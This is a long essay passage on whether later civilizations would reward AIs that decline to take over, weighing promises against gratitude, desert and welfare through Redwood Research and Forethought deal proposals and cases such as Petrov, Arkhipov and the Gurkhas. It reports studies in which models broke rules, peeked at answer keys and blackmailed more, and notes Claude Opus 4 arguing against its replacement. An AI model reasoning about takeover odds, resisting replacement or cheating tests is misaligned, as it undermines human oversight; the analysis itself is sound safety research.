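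Redwood Research's proposal keeps this condition. Developers would satisfy an AI's cheap preferences unless they caught it behaving dangerously. For example, if an AI wanted a high score for its work, they could give it the top score after every task, with a small bonus for doing the task well. Suppose this gave the AI 99% of the satisfaction it could get from a successful takeover, and it was 80% confident that the developers would keep their word. An AI with no more ambitious preferences would then attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above about 79%.

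Redwood Research compares unmet preferences to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat, so most stable societies try to make sure people have another way. Hunger can be useful, because a hungry dog works harder for food, and an AI that already had what it wanted might become lazy. But a hungry dog that finds a spilled bag of food has little reason to listen to its trainer. Similarly, an AI doing research that humans can't check may be able to get what it wants without doing the work properly.

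The outcome could be worse if the AI also has a small desire for power. If nine-tenths of its motivation is a desire for things the developers can easily provide and one-tenth is ambition, ambition may be its main remaining motive once the developers have satisfied the rest. Redwood Research also doesn't expect the method to restrain AIs that are vastly more powerful than humanity, which are the AIs that simulation deterrence is for.

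Treating AIs well may also make them safer without working as an incentive. Researchers have usually seen AI welfare as an ethical question, and Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) argued that it may conflict with safety. For instance, many safety tests deceive the AI about its situation, which would be troubling if the AI had interests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) argues against leaving the subject to ethicists. It defines functional welfare as the welfare-like behaviour and dispositions that vary with how well a model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. Functional welfare can affect what the model does whether or not the model feels anything.

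They tested the idea on Google's Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. The model showed more frustration on several measures and broke rules more often. The rate at which it looked at the answer key rose by 38 percentage points. In earlier work they describe, Sofroniew and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it more desperate, and its blackmail rate in a test rose from 22% to 72%.

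If powerful AIs work in the same way, an AI that people have treated well may be less likely to harm them, even if nobody offers it a reward. But that treatment has to come from the people who train and use the AI, before it makes its choice. A server that a later civilization provides comes too late to change the AI's state of mind, unless the AI was expecting it.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, from November 2025, comes closer to a floor than Redwood Research's proposal does. The company committed to keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it releases publicly and of models it uses heavily itself from then on. The commitment lasts at least as long as the company exists and does not depend on how a model behaved.

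One reason was safety, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and misbehaved when it had no ethical way to resist. Another was that models may have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Anthropic also began interviewing models before retiring them, without committing to do what they asked. It is considering giving past models some means of pursuing their interests, which it thinks would matter more if evidence of morally relevant experience grew and its use of a model had gone against the model's interests. This would be the kind of compensation simulators might owe.

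Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to paying users and gave it a place to publish weekly essays, because the model had said it wanted to keep sharing its reflections. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for every model.

That January, Anthropic also published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training to shape the model's values. In its summary, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has any consciousness or moral status. It says it cares about Claude's wellbeing partly "for Claude's own sake" and partly because wellbeing may affect the model's judgement and safety. This is a welfare reason, but caring about a model's wellbeing commits the company to much less than listing what it owes the model would.

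*Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's policy of keeping model weights a welcome precedent but doubts that it directly benefits the models much. A stored model isn't running, so the benefit may depend on whether anyone runs it again.

*On model weight preservation* raises the problem that keeping a model's weights might be reckless. If Anthropic had to shut down a model because it was dangerously good at designing biological weapons, someone could steal the stored weights, or another AI could help the model escape. A civilization with superintelligent guards could store a hostile AI with less risk, so it could offer a minimum level of treatment even to AIs that a company today might have to destroy.

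### When a generous floor weakens the incentive

The better a civilization treats every AI, the less an AI may care about the extra reward for sparing humans, just as a well-fed dog may care less about a trainer's treats.

Suppose an AI wants only to survive. If every AI gets a server, this one already has what it wants, and a reward of ten planets adds nothing. Matolcsi instead makes this AI's chance of survival depend on how it behaves, which lowers the guaranteed minimum for an AI that would have been satisfied with the usual one.

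A civilization that cared about AI welfare would find it hard to defend flipping a coin to decide whether to switch off an AI that had left everyone alone, when running that AI would take almost none of its resources. It could instead give every AI a long and pleasant life, and reserve an endless one for those that spare humans. An AI that wanted to live as long as possible would still have something to gain by sparing humans. But an AI that cared only about living forever might not be satisfied with a long life, and creating it on those terms would then break Matolcsi's rule.

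An AI with modest ambitions raises a milder version of the problem. If it wants one planet for a garden and has little use for a second, a civilization that gives every AI a planet has almost nothing left to offer it as a reward for sparing humanity.

The problem disappears for an AI that wants as many planets as possible. A comfortable server does almost nothing for its goal, so the civilization can make the server as comfortable as it likes without weakening the incentive. Even if every AI received a planet, ten more would be worth just as much to this one. But those ten would have to be added to what every AI receives. If the civilization fixed a sparing AI's total at ten, each planet it gave to every AI would reduce the extra reward by one.

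## Checking how past societies treated those who held back

Nobody can yet observe how a future civilization would reward its benefactors, but there is a record of how earlier societies treated theirs. In an online discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about what to expect. The discussion began with a question about how to save for retirement when advanced AI might end property rights.

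Habryka thought that if the arrival of AI went well for humanity, many people would want to reward those who had helped. He expected to spend some of his own resources on simulating the past and giving past humans incentives to do good. He thought there was about a 70% chance that a civilization in that position would spend "a decent amount of resources" on such incentives. Kwa was pessimistic because he thought large material rewards for doing good had been rare in history. He would have felt better if an AI company or a government had ever mentioned paying such rewards on a serious scale. The rate he had in mind was a hundred-millionth of everything within humanity's reach for each one-in-a-million cut in the risk of catastrophe, or 1% for removing the whole risk.

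Habryka conceded that money is a less common reward than honour, and thought people's instincts about status were the better guide to the future. He also pointed out that any employer will say they want to reward good work, even one-off work. Another commenter replied that they knew of no workplace that rewards former employees. An AI that has permanently bound itself not to harm humans is much like a former employee, because nobody needs anything more from it.

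### Two officers and a prize

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and planes surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59, which had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. It carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has pieced together what probably happened next. Searchlights and cannon fire convinced the captain, Valentin Savitsky, that war had begun, and he called for an urgent dive and for his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

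The submarine commanders left the incident out of their draft report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. Arkhipov did not want the credit. When he finally described that night in public, in 1997, he didn't mention his own part, and he was angry with the journalist who had revealed how close the captain came to using the torpedo.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity's survival, gave Arkhipov's daughter and grandson $50,000 on the 55th anniversary of the incident, though nobody had promised him anything. In *Future Of Life Award 2017* (2017), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, describes the prize as an expression of gratitude that Arkhipov would have liked to see go to his family. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder, gave another reason, which was that new technologies may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so the world will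 badly need more people like Arkhipov. This is close to what Habryka predicted, since Tallinn wanted to honour a past act partly for the sake of future ones.

The next award went to Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to report an attack. He told his commanders it was a false alarm before he knew that it was. Investigators later found that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

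His superiors questioned him for hours and disciplined him for failing to keep his logbook during the emergency. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, a short biography from the agency that runs a former American missile site he once visited, adds that they denied him promotion and reassigned him, and that he retired early. At 64 he was living on a pension of $180 a month. He told the reporter for the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* that a reward would have meant admitting the technology was faulty, "and nobody wanted to do that". (Accounts differ on whether he got nothing. According to The Daily Star's *'The man who saved the world' dies in Russia*, he received an award for services to the Fatherland some months later, though the incident itself stayed secret.)

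Petrov received recognition after the Soviet Union had collapsed and his story had become public. Hill Post reported that he won a German peace prize worth 25,000 euros when he was 73. The Future of Life Institute awarded him $50,000 in 2018, a year after his death, and his daughter collected the award in New York. *$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII* (Tegmark, 2018) recounts that his son missed the flight because the American embassy had delayed his visa. Former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said at the ceremony that Petrov "deserves humanity's profound gratitude".

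Petrov always said he had just been doing his job, and Arkhipov's daughter said much the same of her father. Some philosophers would agree that doing your duty doesn't earn thanks, but few people who hear the story agree.

The prizes were tiny compared with the benefit. If a nuclear war would have killed a billion people, $50,000 is a dollar for every twenty thousand lives. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows whether war would otherwise have followed. The institute credits Arkhipov with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war, whereas the National Security Archive says he calmed his captain down at the right moment. But even a one in a thousand chance of saving a billion people is a million lives in expectation, or twenty for each dollar.

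The $50,000 prizes came from a charity founded in 2014, not from the Soviet Union or the United States, though both countries survived. Billions of people had reason to be grateful, but the reward depended on whoever happened to organize a ceremony.

### Filipino veterans and the word "active"

Unlike Arkhipov and Petrov, the Filipinos who fought under American command in the Second World War had reason to expect a reward, and their government at the time had encouraged them to expect it.

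In July 1941, President Roosevelt called the forces of the Philippines, then an American possession, into American service. According to *Soldiers of a forgotten empire*, the status of more than a quarter of a million Filipino soldiers was still in doubt when Japan surrendered. The US military and the Veterans Administration had led them to believe they would qualify for the GI Bill, the 1944 law that gave American veterans medical care, housing support and education.

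It is less clear that anyone had promised the benefits. *From Corregidor To Congress’ Corridors* (M-VETS, 2019), from a law school clinic for veterans, says Roosevelt promised them. *Oral Testimony of Sidath Viranga Panangala* (2007), given to a Senate committee, suggests something more like a settled reading of the law. Officials believed that the Filipinos had been in active service in the US armed forces, and everyone in active service was eligible.

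General Omar Bradley, who ran the Veterans Administration, told senators that full benefits for the Philippine army would cost about $3 billion over 75 years. In February 1946 Congress voted that army $200 million and attached a clause under which its wartime service "shall not be deemed" active service for the purpose of benefits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Filipino Veterans' Benefits* (2009), the aim was to reduce what the United States would later have to pay. The veterans kept compensation for disability and death, at one peso for every dollar an American would have received. A second law, in May, limited the benefits of Filipinos who had enlisted after the fighting ended.

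Senator Carl Hayden, who helped write the clause, argued that the money would do more good if Congress spent it on Philippine roads and ports, and that veterans needed steady jobs rather than monthly payments from the United States. His argument had some basis, since Congress was also setting aside up to $620 million for war damage and rebuilding. But Hayden was deciding what would be good for people who had expected to be paid, as a civilization might decide that an AI would be better off with a comfortable server than with ten planets.

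President Truman objected to the first law even as he signed it. He said it did not release the United States from its "moral obligation" to the veterans, who had fought as American nationals under the American flag (Truman Library, 1946). He ordered officials to draw up a plan, and repeated the point when he sent Congress a bill in July 1947 (Truman Library, 1947). Truman acknowledged the debt within days of the decision not to pay it, but his acknowledgment did not get the veterans their full benefits.

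Later Congresses restored some benefits, such as hospital care and burial payments, often at half the American rate. In 2008 the Senate passed a bill that would have paid single Filipino veterans living outside the United States $3,600 a year. The bill would have covered the cost by ending a supplementary pension for some American veterans over 65, and the House removed the Filipino provisions. The economic stimulus law of February 2009 instead gave the veterans a one-time payment of $15,000 if they were American citizens and $9,000 if they were not. The smaller sum equaled two and a half years of the pension in the Senate bill. The law treated the payment as a settlement of most future claims.

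The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Stimulus Bill Provides $198 Million for Filipino Veterans* (2009) announced this as recognition of their service in the war. By December 2017, 71 years after the clause, the department had granted 18,983 claims, refused 23,772 and paid out about $226 million, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *WWII Filipino Veterans Equity Compensation (FVEC) Fund*. That is roughly one payment for every thirteen men who had served. Most of the others had presumably died. Prices had risen about elevenfold since 1946, so $226 million was worth around $20 million in the money of Bradley's estimate, or less than 1% of his $3 billion. (His figure included benefits that the veterans did receive, so the true shortfall was smaller.)

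Gratitude may explain why members of Congress kept returning to the subject for six decades, but the amount depended on politics. American taxpayers, most of them born after the war, provided the money. Values changed between 1946 and 2009 in ways that helped the veterans, which suggests that a later civilization might care more about old debts than people do now, though some worry it will care less. However, the Filipino veterans had to live into their eighties to benefit from the change.

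An AI might also notice that Congress avoided paying by deciding that these men had not been in active service, without declaring that the United States would break its word to men who had. Matolcsi's conditions would allow something similar. A civilization that regretted having to give the reward could conclude that an AI did not qualify because it had not really left its humans free, or had guessed too early that its world was a simulation.

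### The Gurkhas and a debt of honour

A few months after the stimulus law, another group of foreign soldiers, the Gurkhas of Nepal, won the right to live in Britain, which nobody had promised them. Gurkhas had fought for Britain since 1815. When they left the army, they normally went home to Nepal on pensions far smaller than a British soldier's, and their terms of service gave them no right to stay in Britain.

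In 2004 the British government allowed Gurkhas who had retired after 1 July 1997 to settle in Britain. It chose that date because that was when the brigade moved its base there from Hong Kong, and it argued that earlier veterans had no close connection with the country. Officials told Tul Bahadur Pun, who had won the Victoria Cross in Burma in 1944, that he hadn't shown strong enough ties to the United Kingdom, though they later let him in. In September 2008 the High Court ruled the policy on earlier veterans unlawful. The government responded in April 2009 with new rules that it estimated would admit about 4,300 of them, though campaigners thought the number would be nearer a hundred.

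The actress Joanna Lumley, whose father had served with the Gurkhas, led a campaign that appealed to a debt of honour. She argued that men who had been ready to die for Britain had earned the right to live there. Ministers replied that letting them settle could bring in 100,000 people, including families, and cost £1.4 billion. On 29 April 2009 the government lost a vote on the issue in the House of Commons by 267 to 246, and on 21 May it gave all former Gurkhas with at least four years' service the right to settle.

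The argument here was based on gratitude, which many people seem to have felt sincerely. But they had presumably felt it in 2004 too. By 2009 there was also a court ruling, a famous and popular campaigner, and a weak government that its opponents were glad to defeat. The public paid for the reward through services for the veterans who came. For the veterans it was substantial but late, since the youngest who had fought in the Second World War were over eighty. Many of them most wanted equal pensions, but pensions for service before 1997 stayed lower, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge to this in 2016.

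The Gurkhas had advantages an AI that spared humanity might lack. They had fought beside British soldiers, whose children remembered them, and people could easily sympathize with an old man who wanted to live near a good hospital. Few people would sympathize enough with a paperclip maximizer to campaign for its right to ten planets.

### Charles Taylor's refuge

The Filipinos and the Gurkhas earned their claims by fighting. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, was closer to the AI in Matolcsi's proposal. He seized power through war, did enormous harm with it, and gave it up in exchange for something he wanted.

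By the summer of 2003 rebels were shelling the Liberian capital, Monrovia. A court set up by the United Nations and Sierra Leone had charged Taylor with crimes against humanity for supporting Sierra Leonean rebels notorious for cutting off people's hands. He had little reason to resign if he would go straight to prison. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, offered him asylum. Other African leaders supported the offer, and the United States went along with it. Taylor resigned on 11 August and moved to a villa in the Nigerian city of Calabar. A week later the Liberian government and the rebels signed a peace agreement.

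Obasanjo protected Taylor for more than two years, although the court demanded his surrender and the US Congress put up a $2 million reward for his capture. Obasanjo said he would hand Taylor over only if an elected Liberian government asked. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf took office as Liberia's elected president in January 2006 and, under American pressure, asked for him in March. Nigeria announced on 25 March that Liberia was free to take him. Taylor disappeared from his villa, and Nigerian border officials caught him near Cameroon on 29 March, the day Obasanjo was due to meet President Bush in Washington. In 2012 the court sentenced Taylor to 50 years in prison.

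Whether Nigeria broke a promise depends on what it had promised. Taylor's supporters thought he had been given lasting safety. Obasanjo could answer that he had always made an exception for an elected Liberian government. Taylor's critics accused Taylor of breaking the deal himself by continuing to meddle in Liberian politics. His refuge lasted two years and seven months. Nigeria bore the burden of sheltering him, and the arrangement brought an earlier end to a siege that had already killed hundreds of civilians.

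The promise to protect Taylor held for a while because Obasanjo had given his word personally and had his own reputation to think of. Nobody protected Taylor out of gratitude. The promise failed once Liberia had a new government that had not made the bargain, and once keeping Taylor became more awkward than giving him up. Most of the people who decided his fate in 2006 had thought all along that he belonged in prison, so they could end his protection without changing their moral views.

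They may well have been right, because his victims had a claim to justice that no Nigerian president could give away. But the next ruler who considers stepping down in exchange for a safe villa has reason to remember what happened to him. So does an AI that has killed people on its way to power and is counting on getting two planets for sparing the rest.

### What a richer society might do differently

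Four episodes can't show how often societies reward their benefactors. People remember these because the neglect was shocking or the dispute was public, while routine rewards, such as a veteran's pension paid on time, don't make the news. The Future of Life Award also selects for neglect, since Tegmark described it in Mental Floss' *Russian Submarine Officer Who May Have Averted Nuclear War* as a prize for heroic acts that went unrewarded at the time. There is a bias in the other direction too, because officers who declined to start a war and whose colleagues, unlike Arkhipov's, never revealed it have received nothing and appear on no list.

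Some societies have lavishly rewarded people who served them. After the Duke of Marlborough defeated the French at Blenheim in 1704, Queen Anne gave him an estate and the Treasury began to pay for a palace on it, although the money stopped when he fell from favour at court. But everyone could see what Marlborough had done. When somebody holds back, nothing unusual happens, so people have to be told that they have a reason to be grateful.

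The cases are more useful for learning what prevents a reward, and a very rich civilization wouldn't face some of these obstacles. Congress balked at spending $3 billion, and British ministers worried about spending £1.4 billion. Giving away ten planets would take a smaller share of the wealth of a civilization that had billions, though those who want to fill every planet with happy lives might still object to losing ten. Simulators with a complete record wouldn't have to rely on old army files or on a journalist tracking down a pensioner.

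Petrov went unthanked because thanking him would have required his superiors to admit that their satellites didn't work. Money was not the obstacle, since either superpower could have found $50,000 in 1983. Abundance does not make people more willing to admit mistakes, and it would not have satisfied Taylor's victims either. If the humans in a simulation were conscious and the AI killed some of them, those victims may object, from their afterlife, to the AI receiving ten planets.

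A rich civilization might also reward an AI generously with something the AI doesn't value. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines superhuman descendants ten million years from now looking back on the people who lived through the arrival of AI. They grant a woman who helped humanity survive the rank of "Forebear" and a precisely calculated fraction of a percent of the credit. A man who devoted himself to getting rich has a slightly larger moon than everyone else, and they think less of him for it. Habryka thought this kind of honour was the most likely to last, and Petrov might have been pleased with it, but a paperclip maximizer would prefer the moon because it could turn it into paperclips.

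## Comparing promises with unpromised reasons when values change

The Filipino veterans waited more than sixty years for their payment. Values changed in that time, but the Congress of 2009 still understood that a country might owe its old soldiers something. An AI that spares humans may have to rely on people much further in the future for its reward, and they might find promises, gratitude and merit as outdated as we find duelling.

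The civilization that decides whether to reward an AI may have different moral views from people today. This possible change in values is the usual reason for doubting a promise to an AI, but it could destroy gratitude or belief in desert just as easily. An AI choosing what to rely on therefore has to consider how much of today's morality each reason depends on.

### What has to last

A promise can motivate a later civilization only if a record of it survives and the people who read it understand its terms and feel bound by what their predecessors said. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi offers planets to an AI that leaves humans alive and free. In a million years, people may disagree about whether a planet-sized computer is a planet, or whether a creature descended from us is a human. Matolcsi partly addresses this problem by saying he will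 judge an AI's improvements to the Earth largely by what he and other people in 2024 would have approved of. A later civilization could interpret the whole pledge by the same standard, but it would make that effort only if it already felt bound by the pledge.

Good records and clear terms aren't enough to protect a commitment when values change. Rich people in medieval England left land to pay priests to pray for their souls. The donors' wishes were clear, but in 1547 Parliament gave the land to the Crown on the ground that such prayers were superstition.

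Later people would reward the AI out of gratitude only if they knew what it did, identified with the humans it spared, and thought that one can owe thanks for restraint. Many philosophers already reject that last idea. If most members of the civilization were digital minds, they might feel closer to the AI than to the humans. They might still help it, but because they saw it as one of their own rather than out of gratitude.

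People who reward the AI because it deserves a reward must believe that it is possible to deserve things. They also need to know what the AI did and perhaps why, but they don't need to feel any connection with the humans it spared.

The civilization could act on a welfare reason without knowing anything about the AI's past, as long as it believed that the AI's life matters. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer that if AIs had moral status, there would be an additional reason to make deals with them, because "we would actually care about these AIs getting some of what they want".

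Whatever the reason for rewarding an AI, the AI must still exist. Simulators have access to the AIs they simulate, but a real AI that refused to join a takeover can be rewarded only if someone stored it.

### Five possible futures

The following table shows which reasons would move five imaginary civilizations. In each case, the AI was promised ten planets and spared people partly because it cared about them. If it had cared only about the planets, the case for gratitude would be much weaker in all five.

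| Civilization | Promise | Gratitude | Desert | Welfare | Extra reward for sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | Only if keeping it does more good than breaking it | No | No | Yes | Probably none |
| Pluralist, with something like today's common-sense morality | Yes, unless the cost is terrible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict promise-keeping, with no other duties to AIs | Yes, to the letter | No | No | No | Ten planets with a promise, nothing without one |
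| Kind but sceptical of desert | Probably, for the sake of an AI that relied on it | Perhaps, as affection | No | Yes | Little without a promise |
| Dismissive of AI interests | Only as a duty to the humans who made it | No | No | No | None, unless people honour their ancestors' wishes |

The total utilitarians count every happy life that the ten planets could have held as a loss, so they aren't being mean. Nate Soares guessed that the loss might be more than proportional to the number of planets, because one big universe could be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. He wrote that two people can have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. But even total utilitarians might pay an AI with horrifying goals if the payment would stop a real AI like it from filling the universe with suffering.

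The strict promise-keepers would apply a promise's conditions as strictly as they honor its offer, so they are worse for an AI to meet than they seem. If the AI left everyone alone but bound itself a day too late, after it had begun testing whether its world was a simulation, they would send it to the server. They would also give nothing to an AI that behaved heroically in a world where nobody had thought to make a promise.

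The kind sceptics believe that no AI deserves more than another, since none chose its own character. A promise could still matter to them, because an AI that gave up a planet in reliance on the promise would be worse off if they broke it. They might therefore reward an AI that spared humanity more than one that harmed it, even though they think neither deserves more.

People who think AIs have no interests might still keep a promise to one for the sake of whoever made the promise. Similarly, someone who believes roses feel nothing may water the ones on her grandmother's grave because her grandmother asked her to. But she might stop in a dry summer, and people who think AIs have no interests would probably consider ten planets a lot to give one, so they might break the promise.

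### Why the most durable reason helps least

Concern for an AI's welfare depends on a single belief and still applies in three of the five futures, but it is also a reason to look after an AI that killed everyone. Gratitude depends on far more beliefs, but where it still applies, it distinguishes between AIs so finely that it may exclude those that spared people only to get the planets.

To treat an AI that spared humanity better than one that harmed it, people must know which is which and think the difference matters. They could lose that knowledge or stop thinking the difference matters.

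A promise can still be a reason to reward the AIs that spared humanity in particular after values change, because the people who made it wrote that distinction into its terms. The later civilization only has to believe that it should keep its predecessors' word, and it needn't have any opinion about whether sparing humans was admirable. In the same way, an executor can pay a legacy to whichever nephew gave up smoking without caring whether anyone smokes. Like gratitude, but unlike kindness, a promise depends heavily on records.

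A civilization could also treat the two kinds of AI differently without any theory of what a sparing AI deserves, because nearly every morality condemns killing. It might want to give every AI a planet out of kindness, but balk at giving one to an AI that had killed billions of people. The planet would then be an extra reward for the other AIs. But the kind sceptics would have trouble justifying excluding the killer, because on their view it couldn't help what it was.

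Caution might have the same effect. Giving a planet to an AI that has rewritten its code so that it can never harm humans is safer than giving one to an AI that was in the middle of killing them. People who cared equally about both AIs might trust only the first with substantial resources. This difference in treatment would last as long as the second AI was dangerous, which might not be long if the civilization had superintelligent guards.

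### An unsigned memo

Some supporters of paying AIs would like a promise and a moral duty to reinforce each other. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an undated memo with no named author, says it is morally right to compensate such AIs for their work, "especially if many people have promised that this will happen". On this view, the promise strengthens a duty that would exist without it.

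The memo's author is probably Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI takeovers. Forethought cites a 2023 work by a Davidson for the idea of committing to pay AIs later, when people can judge what they did, which is also the memo's main proposal. This evidence is indirect, and Redwood Research lists the memo without naming an author.

The memo is about AIs that cooperated with humans when they could have helped other AIs take over. Once people had learned to make AIs safe and had become very rich, they would work out which earlier AIs had cooperated and give them a huge amount of "whatever the AI wants". The memo opens with a warning that its argument is deliberately forceful, to provoke disagreement.

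Its moral argument is mostly about work, and it presents compensation as a way to avoid exploiting AIs. It suggests telling critics who object to forcing AIs to work that the AIs will be compensated if it turns out they didn't want to do the job. It also argues that fairness calls for something when an AI cooperates with its makers despite being in conflict with them.

People owe wages for work they have forced out of someone, even if they never mentioned money. This is a good unpromised reason to pay an AI that did years of useful research and turned down every chance to sabotage it. It applies less well to a simulated AI that seizes a world, because that AI stopped working for anyone when it took over. The memo also recommends running simulations in which people would pay each copy that cooperated, but its argument about wages doesn't show that they would owe those copies anything without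 a promise.

The memo acknowledges that people who have won may not want to spend resources on paperclips, but gives reasons to think they would keep their promises. Doing so would take very little of what they had by then, and most people would have little use for a larger share of the universe. The transition might be over within a few decades, so many of those who promised would still be alive. They would need to feel bound by their own past promises rather than those of strangers from long ago, but Wei Dai's example of the child with the comic books shows how even that can fail. A footnote concedes that the upheaval might leave people unwilling to honour their promises, or unable to if a faction had taken over.

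It also concludes that AIs that helped would receive their compensation if an AI that shares human goals distributes most of the resources by extrapolating human values. This roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. But if Matolcsi is right that thinking for longer would turn him into a total utilitarian, and most people are like him, an AI that extrapolated their values would reach total utilitarianism sooner and give the paperclip maximizer nothing.

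The memo suggests leaving the amount open. One idea is to pay an AI in proportion to how much it reduced the risk of catastrophe, so an AI that reduced it by five percentage points might get 5% of the future's resources. According to the memo, people probably couldn't credibly promise that much. It suggests saying instead that the payment will be fair and, if at all possible, comfortably enough to have made cooperation worthwhile for the AI.

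People today would find it easier to promise a "fair" payment than a fixed price. But that promise gives little protection against value change, because later people will use their own idea of fairness. The kind sceptics could give every AI the same comfortable server, call that fair, and sincerely believe they had kept the promise. The phrase "comfortably enough" is harder to reinterpret, since it depends on what the AI wanted.

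### One person in a thousand

In August 2025, Lukas Finnveden made a more hopeful prediction about AIs that could together get most of what they want from a millionth of the universe's resources. He thinks they would probably get that much even if nobody made them any particular promise. If some of the first generally intelligent AIs helped humans prevent a takeover because they hoped for payment, he expects that at least one person in a thousand would sympathize and want to give them at least a thousandth of that person's wealth. If the sympathizers are about as rich as everyone else, this comes to at least a millionth of all wealth.

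Even a millionth of the galaxies we could reach is a lot. Matolcsi uses Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses us three galaxies, or one five-billionth of what we could reach. That puts the total at 15 billion galaxies, and a millionth of it at 15,000. If each galaxy had a hundred billion planets, the sympathizers could give ten planets each to 150 trillion AIs.

Finnveden's prediction requires only that a small minority of people feel these AIs should get something, whether out of gratitude, pity or a sense of fair play. Nobody has to owe the AIs gratitude, and small minorities give money to more unusual causes. But the AIs he describes helped real people keep control of the world. Fewer people might sympathize with a simulated AI that had taken over a planet full of actors.

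Finnveden doesn't expect a promise to change much, because he thinks these AIs would probably get their millionth anyway. He guesses that strong promises might raise an AI's confidence by about ten percentage points. For example, a promise could prevent an AI company from failing to save the AI's weights or never releasing the information that other people would need to repay it.

He thinks a promise would matter more if the AI wanted something that only its makers could easily provide. It might want control over all future copies of itself, or want its original data centre to keep logging high scores for it forever. Even sympathizers who owned thousands of galaxies couldn't give it that control if the company had already released its weights to everyone.

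### When only a few people have power

Finnveden's prediction depends on his expectation that, in most futures where humans keep control, a wide range of them will have some power. Suppose each person with power has a one in a thousand chance of sympathizing, whatever the others think. The chance that at least one of them sympathizes is then almost 100% if ten thousand people have power, 63% if a thousand do, about 1% if ten do, and 0.1% if there is a single ruler.

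A sympathetic ruler could give much more, because a thousandth of that person's property would be a thousandth of everything. The larger gift exactly makes up for the lower chance of getting one, so the average gift is a millionth of the universe however many people share power. An AI that valued every extra planet as much as the last would therefore have no reason to mind a dictatorship, but an AI that wanted only a small gift would mind very much, since its chance of getting anything would fall from near certainty to one in a thousand.

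Billions of free people could produce the same result if they all came to agree, perhaps because they had all taken advice from the same superintelligence. Matolcsi thought Soares might be expecting something like this, and replied that a future in which not even a tiny faction rejected total utilitarianism, or in which such a faction couldn't act on its values, "doesn't sound very Glorious". He may be right, but an AI still has to consider that such a future could happen. The future in which one AI distributes everything by extrapolating human values has the same weakness, unless that AI sets something aside for people who disagree with the majority.

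When power is concentrated, whether a promise works better than an unpromised reason depends on who holds the power. The head of the company that made the promise might keep it out of pride, even if nobody in the company felt any sympathy for the AI. A rival who had taken over might be glad to disown the promise, much as Liberia's new government did not feel bound by the bargain that had protected Charles Taylor.

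### What a promise adds

Gratitude doesn't determine the size of a reward, whereas a promise can specify what an AI must do, by when, and how many planets it will get. The AI can also look for evidence that people mean the promise. Forethought describes a range of ways to provide that evidence. The simplest is for individuals to make personal promises to AIs. Companies could go further by adopting honesty policies or setting up teams to pay AIs, and somebody could found a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. The most ambitious option would be to let AIs own property and make contracts by law.

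An AI can learn something by reading about a trust, but it has no similar way to look up how grateful people will be in a million years. Even with a trust, Forethought recognizes that the AI might still doubt whether a radically transformed society would pay, and suggests building a long record of small payments. A commenter on Redwood Research's proposal for deals with AIs also recommended paying early, once people have confirmed that an AI helped them, because this would build confidence in the scheme. The record would be weaker evidence about payments that are much later or much larger.

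Finnveden gives an example of how doubt could reduce the value of a sincere promise to an AI. If people offered it half of all future resources, he thinks there might be a 50% chance that they would follow through, and that the AI might halve that probability again because it can't fully trust the evidence it sees. The offer would then be worth an eighth of all future resources in expectation.

Promises can also lead people to keep things they might otherwise throw away. Redwood Research proposes a foundation with trustees who represent the AIs' interests. After making a deal with an AI, the company would donate money to the foundation for that AI's benefit, and the trustees would invest most of it until people could check whether the AI had kept its side. They would also make sure someone stored the AI's weights, its important conversations and records of what it did. The AI would mainly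 have to trust the trustees instead of the company. The law isn't designed to hold trustees to such a mission, so Redwood Research would look for people who care about it. Those people would eventually have to find successors who cared as much, and value change could affect a foundation as easily as a parliament.

The same records would help an AI that relied on gratitude. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* would have an imaginary AI company save the weights of every model it deployed, unless the model asked it not to. When the company deceived a model in a test, it would also keep the prompts and context, so that people could later deal with the model in the exact state in which it made its choice.

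A promise gives people a second reason to reward the AIs. Even people who feel no gratitude might want others to be able to trust them. Redwood Research suggests that civilizations that keep their word might refuse to trade with one that doesn't, even if they could never communicate with it and could only predict how it would behave. If this is true, it might persuade even the total utilitarians, since a good trading partner could be worth more than ten planets. A commenter objected that a civilization can't choose to stop resembling others like it, and that breaking its promises would just be evidence that those others break theirs.

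But one reader told Finnveden that AI companies can't come close to guaranteeing how anyone will treat their models in the long term, and worried that promising it would make human promises less credible. In Forethought's draft, the imaginary company says only that it intends to compensate AIs harmed by helping it, if it can do so without significant harm to its other interests, and that it can't yet make firm commitments. This is honest, but it leaves the AI relying mostly on the company's goodwill, roughly as it would have without the policy.

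### Whether a promise can spoil a gift

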